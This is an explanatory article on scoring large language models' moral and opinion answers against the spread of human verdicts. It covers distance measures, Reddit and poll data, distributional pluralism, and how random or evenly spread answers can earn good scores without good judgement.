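# How AI moral judgements can match the spread of human opinion and still be bad judgements

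## Scoring moral verdicts against a spread of human answers

People now take everyday moral questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They might ask whether it was wrong to skip a cousin's wedding or to refuse to pay for a brother's studies. These questions have no answer key, so researchers assess the models' answers by comparing them with people's. They give the same dilemmas to both and record each verdict, meaning the final answer, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

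The usual test takes the most common human verdict as the correct one and counts how often the model agrees with it. Some newer tests instead use a distribution-matching score, meaning any score that rises as the frequencies of the model's verdicts get closer to the human ones. If 60% of people find an action acceptable, the model scores best when 60% of its answers call it acceptable. Such a score describes the spread of a model's answers over many calls and is much less informative about the answer one person gets. A model can score well while answering at random from call to call, or while telling two users opposite things about the same facts. Evasive answers can also raise the score, depending on how evaluators count them.

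### A question that splits people 60/40

About 41% of fliers thought it rude to recline an airline seat in FiveThirtyEight's *41 Percent Of Fliers Think You're Rude If You Recline Your Seat*, a survey with 1,040 respondents. We can round this to 40 people in 100 who call reclining not acceptable, and assume the other 60 call it acceptable. Those shares are the human answer distribution for this dilemma, meaning the proportion of a stated group of people who give each verdict.

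A majority label reduces the 60/40 split to "acceptable". A question that 99 people in 100 answered "acceptable" would get the same label, so an evaluator using only labels cannot check whether a model treats the contested case differently from the obvious one. The label also gives full credit to a model that always answers "acceptable" and none to one that always answers "not acceptable", although four people in ten would give that second answer.

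Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, made an early case for keeping the whole distribution of verdicts. They collected 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 real-life anecdotes, and they wanted a model to predict when a community would divide as well as what it would mostly say. They also argued that human performance is a poor ceiling, because any one person will often miss the majority label when people disagree. On F1, an accuracy measure that they averaged over the possible labels, human judges reached 0.49 on the test set, but they estimated that a predictor given the true share of each verdict for every anecdote would reach 0.71. For divisive questions they recommended comparing distributions directly, with total variation distance (defined below) or with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the verdicts people chose.

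### Collecting the human verdicts

Opinion polls are one source of human verdicts. Another, which several benchmarks use for personal conflicts, is r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum started in 2013. Users describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and their reasons. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from the forum.

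Commenters use a fixed set of abbreviations, so a program can easily extract their verdicts. Lourie and colleagues counted the shares below in one portion of their data.

| Label | Stands for | Who is in the wrong | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The person who posted | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% |
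| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody | 4.8% |
| INFO | Not enough information | No verdict yet | 2.1% |

Benchmark builders often simplify the range of verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) kept only the NTA and YTA comments and recoded them as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". It reports that these two labels make up 98.6% of all verdicts, but the shares it gives for each, 63% and 27%, add up to 90%. In the *Scruples* data, the two labels cover 84%. Keeping only these labels leaves out everyone who thought that both sides had behaved badly or that neither had.

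The commenters are not a cross-section of humanity either. Yudkin and colleagues note that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, and that asking whether someone is "the asshole" may lead commenters to judge character more than conduct. The forum does provide plenty of disagreement. Yudkin and colleagues count a post as controversial when the weighted share of comments that fault the poster is between one third and two thirds. The seat question, with 40% against, would qualify.

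### Obtaining the model's distribution

In a poll, the spread comes from asking many people for one verdict each. A model is a single system, so the evaluator has to get a spread from it some other way.

The most direct way to get a spread of verdicts from a language model is repeated sampling. The model draws each next word at random from a list of weighted candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different calls. Russo and colleagues called each model once for every human verdict they had on a dilemma and counted how often it answered "acceptable". Their final set holds 51,776 human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas, which works out to an average of about 32 calls per dilemma for each model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a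 variant that needs fewer calls, in which the model writes out 30 answers in one reply.

A second method reads the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The evaluator labels the answers A and B, presents the question, and looks up the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next word. This needs only one call and has no sampling noise, but the result is harder to interpret. Lourie and colleagues point out that a probability of 0.5 could mean a 50% chance that everybody picks an answer, or certainty that half of people do. They changed the last layer of their own models to output a range of possible splits, which was meant to distinguish uncertainty about what people think from knowledge that they disagree.

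The evaluator can also ask the model to state the percentages. This task requires knowledge of people's opinions and doesn't commit the model to a verdict.

These methods can give quite different distributions for the same model. Meister and colleagues told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model gave to heads and tails were far from the bias in the prompt, but its strings of 30 flips and its stated percentages came much closer. The pattern held on survey questions, where GPT-4's average distance from the human answers was 0.55 when measured from its option probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote 30 answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore warn against treating the three methods as interchangeable, and ask researchers to report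 the temperature, the prompt format, the order of the options and the number of samples. A score without those details is hard to interpret, since a person who asks for advice receives a single draw and never sees the percentages.

Estimating a split from a limited number of answers introduces error on both the human and the model side. If a population splits 60/40, the share of "acceptable" in a random sample of 32 people has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With eight people, the median number of verdicts per anecdote in *Scruples*, it is about 17 points. Meister and colleagues measured the same effect on the model's side and found that even samples of 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution were an average distance of 0.115 from it. Small differences between two models' scores may therefore be due to sampling error.

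### Measuring the gap

The evaluator then calculates how far apart the human distribution, P, and the model's distribution, Q, are. In the seat example, P is (0.6, 0.4). If the model answers "acceptable" nine times in ten, Q is (0.9, 0.1).

Total variation distance adds up the differences over all possible answers and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In this example, the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. With only two possible answers, it equals the difference between the two distributions in the share of either answer, which is the measure Russo and colleagues use. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

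Scoring models by their distance from the human distribution, rather than by whether they match the majority label, changes which models look good. If 60% of people call an act acceptable, a model that always answers "acceptable" agrees with the majority but is 0.4 away from the human distribution. A model that answers "acceptable" 40% of the time is only 0.2 away, even though it usually gives the minority answer.

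Jensen–Shannon divergence works through the midpoint of the two distributions, M = ½ (P + Q), which in the example is (0.75, 0.25). It averages how far P and Q each diverge from M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / M(y)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution describes data that follow another. With logarithms to base 2, the two KL terms in the example are 0.078 and 0.105, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.091. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.30. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.063 and the distance is 0.25. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask authors to say which quantity and which base they used. Using M keeps the Jensen–Shannon divergence finite, whereas KL taken directly from P to Q becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave.

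Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers. It is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the probability moved times the number of steps it travels. Suppose people rate reclining as "fine", "somewhat rude" or "very rude" in shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One model gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Total variation is 0.2 for both, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, because the same 0.2 of probability has moved two steps instead of one.

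Entropy belongs beside these measures, although it is not a distance. It describes how evenly one distribution spreads over the answers:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A model that always gives the same verdict has entropy 0, and an even split between two verdicts has entropy 1, the maximum for two answers. A 60/40 split has entropy 0.97, and a 90/10 split has 0.47. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers divide by the maximum to get normalised entropy. Entropy ignores which answer is which, so a model that splits 40/60 has the same entropy as a population that splits 60/40, even though their majorities are opposite. How evenly a model spreads its verdicts can still change its score on an opinion survey considerably, whatever the model's leanings.

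No single number measures everything that matters about the match. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across three answers and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Total variation is only 0.1, yet the model gives no probability to the answer that one person in ten chose. All of these measures also consider only the marginal distribution, which is how often each verdict occurs on one question, regardless of who asked, how they worded it, and what the model answered to other questions.

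### The ideal behind the scores

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the ideal behind these scores its now standard name, distributional pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that group is. They also describe two other ways for a model to reflect human variety. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers (it is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable). A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a particular perspective that a user or developer specifies. On the seat question, the Overton model would present the case for the recliner and the case for the passenger behind. The steerable model could answer as a very tall traveller might, and the distributional model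 would say "acceptable" in six calls out of ten.

Sorensen and colleagues intended distributional pluralism mostly for research. A social scientist may want to simulate a population, or to pilot a survey on a model before paying for human respondents. The researcher then needs the full spread of answers, so a model that always returned the majority view would be useless.

They also acknowledged problems with the idea. A model that matches a population will often give common opinions, including harmful ones; they suggested that a filter for reasonableness might help. Someone must also choose the population, and the right choice is far from obvious for a general chatbot with users everywhere. Polls on the seat question show how much this choice can matter. In YouGov's *Is it acceptable or unacceptable for a person to recline their seat* (2024), 2,601 British adults split 31% to 48% over reclining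 on a daytime flight, with 20% on neither side. If those figures follow the order of the question, most Britons with an opinion disapprove. Americans leaned the other way, 55% to 26%, in YouGov's *Airplane Etiquette*, which did not specify a daytime flight. Excluding the undecided, a model that matched the Americans perfectly would still be 0.29 away from the British in total variation. Lourie and colleagues had similarly warned about applying one community's norms to another.

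Averages can hide the same problem inside a single country. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of something and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two figures. The model's overall split is 50/50, like the population's, so the total variation distance between them is zero.

The remaining limit is randomness, which Sorensen and colleagues call undesirable where "the behavior of a model needs to be tightly controlled", as in customer support. They do not list moral advice among the applications of distributional pluralism. They discuss advice under Overton pluralism, on the grounds that models often advise confidently but inconsistently and that people deliberate better when they see several views. Russo and colleagues do score advice by its distribution, but they concede that this assumes users ask the model the same question repeatedly, when in practice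 a user often gets one reply.

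## One dilemma, several very different models, the same score

A model can produce a 60/40 split of verdicts in several ways, and these have very different consequences for someone who asks only once or twice. The airline seat question, which splits people 60/40 in favour of "acceptable", is enough to show this. Suppose that five models answer it:

- A per-call randomiser draws a fresh verdict on every call, with the human shares as its probabilities.
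- A per-user lottery draws one verdict for each user, with the same probabilities, and repeats it whenever that user asks again.
- A wording-dependent model always gives the same verdict to the same phrasing. An evaluator has written ten phrasings. Six of them, such as "Is it OK to recline?", get "acceptable", and four, such as "Is it rude to recline?", get "not acceptable".
- A value-following model bases its verdict on values that the user has stated. It answers "acceptable" to people who think passengers may use whatever they paid for, who make up 60% of its users. It answers "not acceptable" to the other 40%, who put the comfort of others first.
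- A majority model always answers "acceptable".

The table below gives each model's total variation distance from the human answers and three measures of consistency. Retest agreement is the probability that two calls with identical prompts give the same verdict. Paraphrase consistency is the probability that two wordings of the same dilemma get the same verdict. Both are for a single user, while the last column compares two users picked at random.

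| Model | Distance from human answers | Retest agreement | Paraphrase consistency | Agreement between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call randomiser | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Per-user lottery | 0, averaged over users | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Wording-dependent | 0, averaged over wordings | 1 | 0.52 | 1 with the same wording, 0.52 with random wordings |
| Value-following | 0, averaged over users | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
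| Majority | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure 0.52 is the chance that two independent draws match. Both are "acceptable" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both are "not acceptable" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Only the per-call randomiser matches people no matter how the evaluator runs the test. If all the calls came from one account, the per-user lottery would return the same verdict every time, giving a distance of 0.4 or 0.6. The wording-dependent model would do equally badly if the evaluator used a single phrasing. Russo and colleagues' basic test repeats one prompt for each dilemma, so of these five models only the randomiser could get a perfect score on it.

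Averaging over wordings also requires deciding how much weight each wording gets. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented moral scenarios to 28 language models in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two options, and weighted the forms equally. The paper points out that a natural weighting would require a model of how typical users ask, so the analyst has to choose a weighting, and the choice can change the result. Suppose nine in ten real users ask whether reclining is rude. The wording-dependent model would then tell only one user in ten that it is acceptable, a distance of 0.5, despite its perfect score on the evaluator's ten phrasings.

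The per-user lottery and the value-following model have identical rows in the table. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to compare users who stated the same values. Two such users always get the same verdict from the value-following model, but only 52% of the time from the lottery. The lottery therefore fails on per-user coherence, which requires that each user gets stable verdicts on the same facts and that verdicts differ between users only for a morally relevant reason. A user's values may not be a good enough reason to change a moral verdict, but unlike a random draw, they are a reason the user could examine and reject.

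### What the marginal distribution leaves out

Every distribution-matching score takes two inputs, the human distribution P and the model's marginal distribution Q. Four of the five models have the same Q, (0.6, 0.4), so they get identical scores on total variation distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence, Wasserstein distance and any other such measure. Collecting more calls wouldn't distinguish them, because it would only make the estimate of Q more precise.

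The evaluator has to keep some of the information that Q discards, and Scherrer and colleagues kept the wording. They first calculated the entropy of a model's answers averaged over all question forms, and then two quantities that help to explain it. The average entropy within a single form, QF-E, measures how uncertain the model's answer is when the wording stays the same. Question-form consistency, QF-C, is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each form's distribution and the average over forms. With equal weights, it follows from these definitions that

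entropy of the averaged answers = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

The entropy of the averaged answers is 0.97 bits for both the per-call randomiser and the wording-dependent model. The randomiser splits 60/40 on each of the ten phrasings, so its QF-E is 0.97 and its QF-C is 1. The wording-dependent model gives a single verdict to each phrasing, so its QF-E is 0 and its QF-C is 0.03.

Scherrer and colleagues found both patterns in real models. Their survey included 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and a few of the smallest models still had unusually high entropy on these. Three small OpenAI models were confident within each form of a question, but their answers changed with the question template and the order of the options. Small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were uncertain within each form, and their behaviour changed little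 from one form to another. These models are obsolete, but the same calculation works for any model that an evaluator can query repeatedly.

### Variation within users and between users

A similar split works for users. Count "acceptable" as 1 and "not acceptable" as 0. If the overall share of "acceptable" is 0.6, the variance of the verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Now let p be the probability that one particular user gets "acceptable" on any given call. By the law of total variance,

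0.24 = average of p(1 − p) over users + variance of p between users

The average of p(1 − p) is the variation within users, or how much the verdict changes when the same person asks again. The variance of p is the variation between users. With the per-call randomiser, p is 0.6 for everybody, so all of the 0.24 variance is within users. With the per-user lottery and the value-following model, p is either 0 or 1 for each user, so all of it is between users. In an intermediate case, half the users have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.4. The overall share is still 0.6, but 0.20 of the variance is within users and 0.04 is between them.

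A distribution-matching score fixes only the total variation in verdicts, not how much of it is within users. This is why 0.52 repeats in the last column of the table. For every model with a perfect match, the total variation is 0.24, so two randomly chosen users who ask separately and in their own words get the same verdict with probability 1 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.52. Retest agreement, the probability that one user gets the same verdict twice, is 1 minus twice the variation within users, so it can be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.

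People's own answers fall between these extremes. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In their larger study, 52 people saw six of these comparisons twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One comparison split the answers 63.2% to 36.8%, close to the split on the seat question. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer 85.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points.

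These figures imply that about 0.10 of the total variance of 0.23 lay within individual participants and about 0.13 between participants. Differences between participants therefore made up about 56% of the variance, compared with 61% and 58% in the other two contested comparisons. The true shares are probably a little lower, because a limited number of repetitions understates how much each person varies. Differences between people thus account for only a little more than half of the human spread. Even so, a participant's answers on two occasions agreed about 80% of the time, while the answers of two different participants agreed about 53% of the time. For a per-call randomiser, these two rates would be the same.

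Other studies also find that people are much steadier than a randomiser. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked again six to eight days later. On average, 14% switched sides, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. A per-call randomiser with a 60/40 split would switch 48% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney task with 404 people over at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. Outside moral judgement, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a data-labelling case study in which disagreement reflected annotators' stable individual tendencies rather than random noise.

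Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give a reason to think that a model should not also copy the way one person's judgements vary over time. Nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but people expect a reason from someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and not immoral on Tuesday. Two incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct.

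Most of the changes in their study also seemed to happen without a reason. People who had changed a judgement between the first two rounds were more likely to change again in the third, and only 16% reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking or talking about it. Keswani and colleagues are more cautious. In their data, instability increased with the difficulty of the comparison and the number of features a person considered, so some of it may come from people still working out what they think. Neither explanation is a reason to add random variation to a model's moral advice.

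### The trade-off between fit and retest agreement

Suppose a model has only the dilemma to go on, so its calls are independent and each one returns "acceptable" with the same probability q. Then

error = |q − 0.6|  
retest agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The table shows what happens as q changes. The last column gives the chance that one of the model's verdicts agrees with a randomly chosen person's, which is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q).

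| q | Error | Retest agreement | Agreement with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 |

Above q = 0.6, every gain in consistency makes the score worse. Such a model would need a q of roughly 0.89 to repeat its answers as reliably as the kidney participants did, about 80% of the time, giving it an error of 0.29. A fair coin has an error of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the majority model, so a coin flip is a useful baseline for any published benchmark of this kind.

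The error of a model that always gives the same verdict on a dilemma equals the share of people who reject that verdict. If 99 people in 100 agree with the model, the error is 0.01 and the conflict hardly matters. If people divide evenly, the error is 0.5 whichever verdict the model gives. Over a set of dilemmas, a model that always gives the majority verdict has an average error equal to the average share of people in the minority. An evaluator who selects contested dilemmas therefore puts consistent models at a disadvantage that better moral judgement can't remove as long as the models must give a single verdict.

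The last column of the table shows that matching the distribution also makes the model a worse guide to what any one person thinks. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain this as a difference between two tasks. Distribution estimation aims to reproduce how often each answer occurs, while response prediction aims to give the single answer most likely to be right. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, the most accurate prediction is heads every time, and predicting tails as often as the coin lands tails will produce more errors. They argue that researchers often treat these tasks as the same, and so describe a model as badly calibrated when its output is a best guess.

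Real models can have q very close to 0 or 1. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares how people and a language model interpret words such as "only". Repeated sampling from the model returned almost the same answer each time, even at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature may have little effect when one answer already has nearly all the probability. The study treats variation across runs of one model as noise around a single judgement, and variation across people as real differences in interpretation. If that also holds for moral questions, raising the temperature until a model reaches 60/40 would match the split in people's answers but not the differences in judgement behind it.

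### Conditioning on the user or reporting the split

The trade-off applies to models that are given only the dilemma. The per-user lottery avoids it by storing each user's verdict, but the differences between users are arbitrary. Russo and colleagues tried a less arbitrary approach. For each verdict, they gave the model a set of values sampled from those that people invoke on similar topics. But these are not the user's own values, and unless the system stored the first set, a person who asked twice could get verdicts based on two different sets.

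A value-following model, which is a case of steerable pluralism, avoids this by using what the user has said. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can lead to stereotyping, and that someone must decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Users may also hear only their own opinions repeated back. For example, a person who puts their own purchase first is told that reclining is fine and never hears the view of the passenger behind.

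Predicting an individual's answers is also difficult. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models simulated "twins" of survey participants from detailed information about each person. One set of twins reached 87.7% of the accuracy that the researchers took as the human ceiling, but its answers varied much less than people's did. On new material, twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, and drifted towards the population average. People's own inconsistency adds to the difficulty. Keswani and colleagues trained small models on each participant's kidney choices, and one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They conclude that when someone's preferences change, the answer an AI should follow depends on whether the change is arbitrary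 or reflects new values.

A value-following model can work perfectly and still score poorly. Suppose 80% of its users, rather than 60%, think that passengers may use what they paid for. Each user still gets the verdict that fits their values, but the model now answers "acceptable" 80% of the time, which is 0.2 away from the poll, because its users differ from the people polled.

Alternatively, the model could report the split, telling every user that about 60 people in 100 find reclining acceptable, perhaps with the main reasons on each side. Retest agreement could then be perfect even if the model knew nothing about the user, and an evaluator could compare the stated percentages with the poll. Wagner and Abend prefer this approach to sampling. In their example, 80% of a population say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that samples from these answers will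 tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. Their objection to sampling applies even when every opinion is legitimate, because each user hears one view with no sign that others exist.

Reporting the split has its own drawbacks. The percentages must be accurate, and Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than those derived from the model's word probabilities. The model also has to say whose opinions it is reporting. Most importantly, someone who asks whether to apologise to the passenger behind them learns how opinion is divided but still has to decide what to do. The split also measures how popular each answer is, which is a poor substitute for an argument when most people are mistaken.

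### Matching only the average rate

The scores so far compare the model with people on one dilemma at a time. A rate-matching score is weaker, because it compares only the average frequency of a verdict over a whole set of questions. Let pᵢ be the share of people who answer "acceptable" on dilemma i, let qᵢ be the model's share, and let n be the number of dilemmas. The two kinds of error are

item-level error = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|  
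rate-matching error = |(1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ qᵢ|

The item-level error and the rate-matching error differ only in whether the evaluator takes absolute values before or after averaging. The rate-matching error averages first, so a dilemma on which the model is too permissive can cancel one on which it is too strict. It is therefore never larger than the item-level error, and it can be much smaller.

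A test might contain ten dilemmas with clear answers. In five of them, such as telling a friend about a surprise party she has already discovered, 95% of people call the act acceptable. In the other five, such as stealing from that friend, only 5% do. The average human rate of "acceptable" is 50%. A model that always gives the unpopular verdict condemns the five harmless acts and approves the five harmful ones, so it also answers "acceptable" 50% of the time. Its rate-matching error is 0, but its item-level error is 0.95. A model that always sides with the majority has the same rate-matching error and an item-level error of 0.05. A fair coin also matches the average rate, with an item-level error of 0.45. The average rate alone is therefore not enough to tell a model with sensible judgement from a coin or from a model that gets every dilemma wrong.

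Russo and colleagues avoid this by taking the difference on each dilemma before they average. The problem with averages also arises in practice. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models take part in a simulated version of a 2010 Korean experiment on instant noodle purchases, whose data had never been public. They compared the models with a crude baseline that pooled all the human answers and ignored the experimental conditions. No model came closer than this baseline to the human distribution of packs bought, and a model could match the human averages well and still be further from the distribution.

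## Survey benchmarks that reward evenly spread answers

Opinion polls record how people's answers are distributed, and two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for comparing models with them. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from about 1,500 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Both benchmarks derive a model's answer distribution from the probabilities it gives to the option letters. OpinionQA compares that distribution with the answers of demographic groups within the United States, while GlobalOpinionQA compares it with the answers of whole countries. It was natural to conclude that the model had absorbed the opinions of the group it matched most closely.

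On OpinionQA, the answers of base models (models trained only to predict text) were closest to those of moderate, lower-income, Protestant or Roman Catholic people. They matched the answers of widowed people and people over 65 poorly. One conjecture was that some groups had contributed more of the training text.

### The census test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a simpler explanation. They asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, which covers subjects such as schooling, health insurance and income. They then compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. People's answers split much more evenly on some questions than on others. The question about sex divides people almost in half, while nearly everyone answers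 "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

The models' answers showed little of this variation, with each model's entropy staying about the same from question to question. The order and lettering of the options strongly influenced their answers. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and the smaller ones tended to put most of their probability on a single letter. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could change GPT-2's apparent population from mostly male to mostly female.

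To remove this bias, the researchers shuffled the options and averaged each model's answers over the different orders. They used every possible order for questions with up to six options, and a sample of orders for questions with more options and for OpenAI's models. The base models' averaged answers were almost perfectly even on every question, regardless of model size. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the answers people gave nationally or in any state. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

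Averaging over option orders can itself produce an even spread. If a model always picks whichever option is labelled A, and each answer is labelled A equally often, the averaged distribution is uniform even though the model always gives the same answer to any single version of the question. With four options, two randomly chosen orders will get the same answer only a quarter of the time. Like the wording-dependent model in the airline seat example, this model changes its answer when the same question is presented differently.

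Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then looked at which groups each model seemed to represent. Among the 50 states, the models were closest to those whose answers had the highest entropy. The researchers found the same trend using the questions and scoring methods of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while widowed people and the over-65s had the least even. Three of the largest models departed from the trend on OpinionQA's surveys when the options were in their original order. The researchers concluded that, with the order randomised, a model's apparent alignment with a group was a proxy for the entropy of that group's answers in all the models and surveys they considered.

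### Why uniform answers score well

To see how this happens, suppose a question has four ordered options, which people choose in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A common score for such questions is 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance. For ordered options, that distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, divided by the largest possible sum, which is 3 here.

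The human running totals after the first three options are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For a uniform model they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The gaps of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.15 add up to 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A model that always gives the most popular answer has running totals of 1, 1 and 1. Its gaps of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1, for a score of about 0.67. A model that always gives the second option scores about 0.73, the highest score possible with one fixed answer.

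The result reverses when people mostly agree. The second column below uses human shares of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

| Model | Score, divided group | Score, mostly agreed group |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answers | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Always the most popular answer | 0.67 | 0.94 |

If the columns describe two groups answering the same question, the uniform model looks much better aligned with the divided group, although it favours no answer. The other model looks better aligned with the group that mostly agrees, even though both groups favour the same answer.

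For one standard measure, the connection with entropy is exact. With k options and a uniform model U, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a group's distribution P is

KL(P‖U) = log₂ k − H(P)

Every group has the same number of options, so ranking groups by how close they are to a uniform model gives the same order as ranking them by entropy. In the example, the divergence is 0.15 bits for the divided group and 1.38 bits for the other. Many moral benchmarks are made up of contested questions, so a model can do well on most of their questions without having any opinion.

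### Shuffling the labels

The same problem complicates comparisons between models. Developers usually train a base model further on instructions or on people's ratings of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to test whether this training moves a model's answers away from the public's. With the training, the Jensen–Shannon distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It hardly changed for OpenAI's GPT-3 family, going from 0.40 to 0.42.

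Entropy also fell after the extra training. The models may have lost some of their fit to public opinion, or just concentrated their answers. Gemma's base version was slightly closer to Japanese answers, at 0.33, than to American ones, although Sorensen and colleagues note that such models learn largely from American English. This suggests that evenly spread answers had helped the base models. Sorensen and colleagues call for more work on the role of entropy.

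A shuffled-label control can separate the two explanations. For each question, the evaluator randomly reassigns the model's probabilities among the answer options. This keeps the entropy the same but removes any information about which answers people prefer. The evaluator then recalculates the similarity and averages it over many shuffles. This average measures the similarity that comes from the spread alone.

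A model that reproduces the shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 exactly scores 1. If its probabilities are shuffled among the answers, its average score over all 24 arrangements is still 0.83, the same as for uniform answers, so only 0.17 of the score depends on giving the right share to the right answer. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, which falls to an average of 0.58 when shuffled. A spread-out model with shuffled probabilities therefore scores higher, on average, than a model that always picks the correct favourite. On the question where 90% of people agree, shuffling a perfect match lowers its average score to 0.56, so giving the right share to the right answer matters much more there.

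To compare a model before and after training, the evaluator would shuffle the answers from both versions. If the base model kept its lead, its advantage would come from its entropy. If the lead disappeared, the advantage would have come from matching more closely which answers people prefer. Like the scores themselves, this control can't detect inconsistent answers.

### Baselines without a model

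Some evaluations from 2026 include baselines that need no language model. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) compared simulated surveys with uniform answers, randomly generated shares, and answers drawn from a normal distribution. They simulated the surveys by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 1,000 people at a time, in three versions that drew personas from social surveys, film reviews or shopping records. They set the temperature to 0, so the spread came from differences between personas, not from random sampling.

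The table shows the best result from the three versions on each measure. "Favourite found" is the proportion of questions on which the most common simulated answer was people's favourite, counting statistical ties as correct. Uniform answers have no favourite, so the last column uses the normal baseline.

| Survey | Total variation, personas | Total variation, uniform | Favourite found, personas | Favourite found, normal |
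|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| OpinionQA, family | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| OpinionQA, politics | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| OpinionQA, food and biomedicine | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

On the first two surveys, every version of the simulation was further from the human answers than a uniform distribution was. The simulations were generally better at identifying the most popular answer, although their lead on the family questions was not statistically significant. Their main fault was that the simulated people agreed with each other too much. On a question about spending on big cities, 58% of people chose the most popular answer, compared with 98% of the simulated people. This excessive agreement is the opposite of the even spread in the census study, and it makes a uniform baseline harder to beat.

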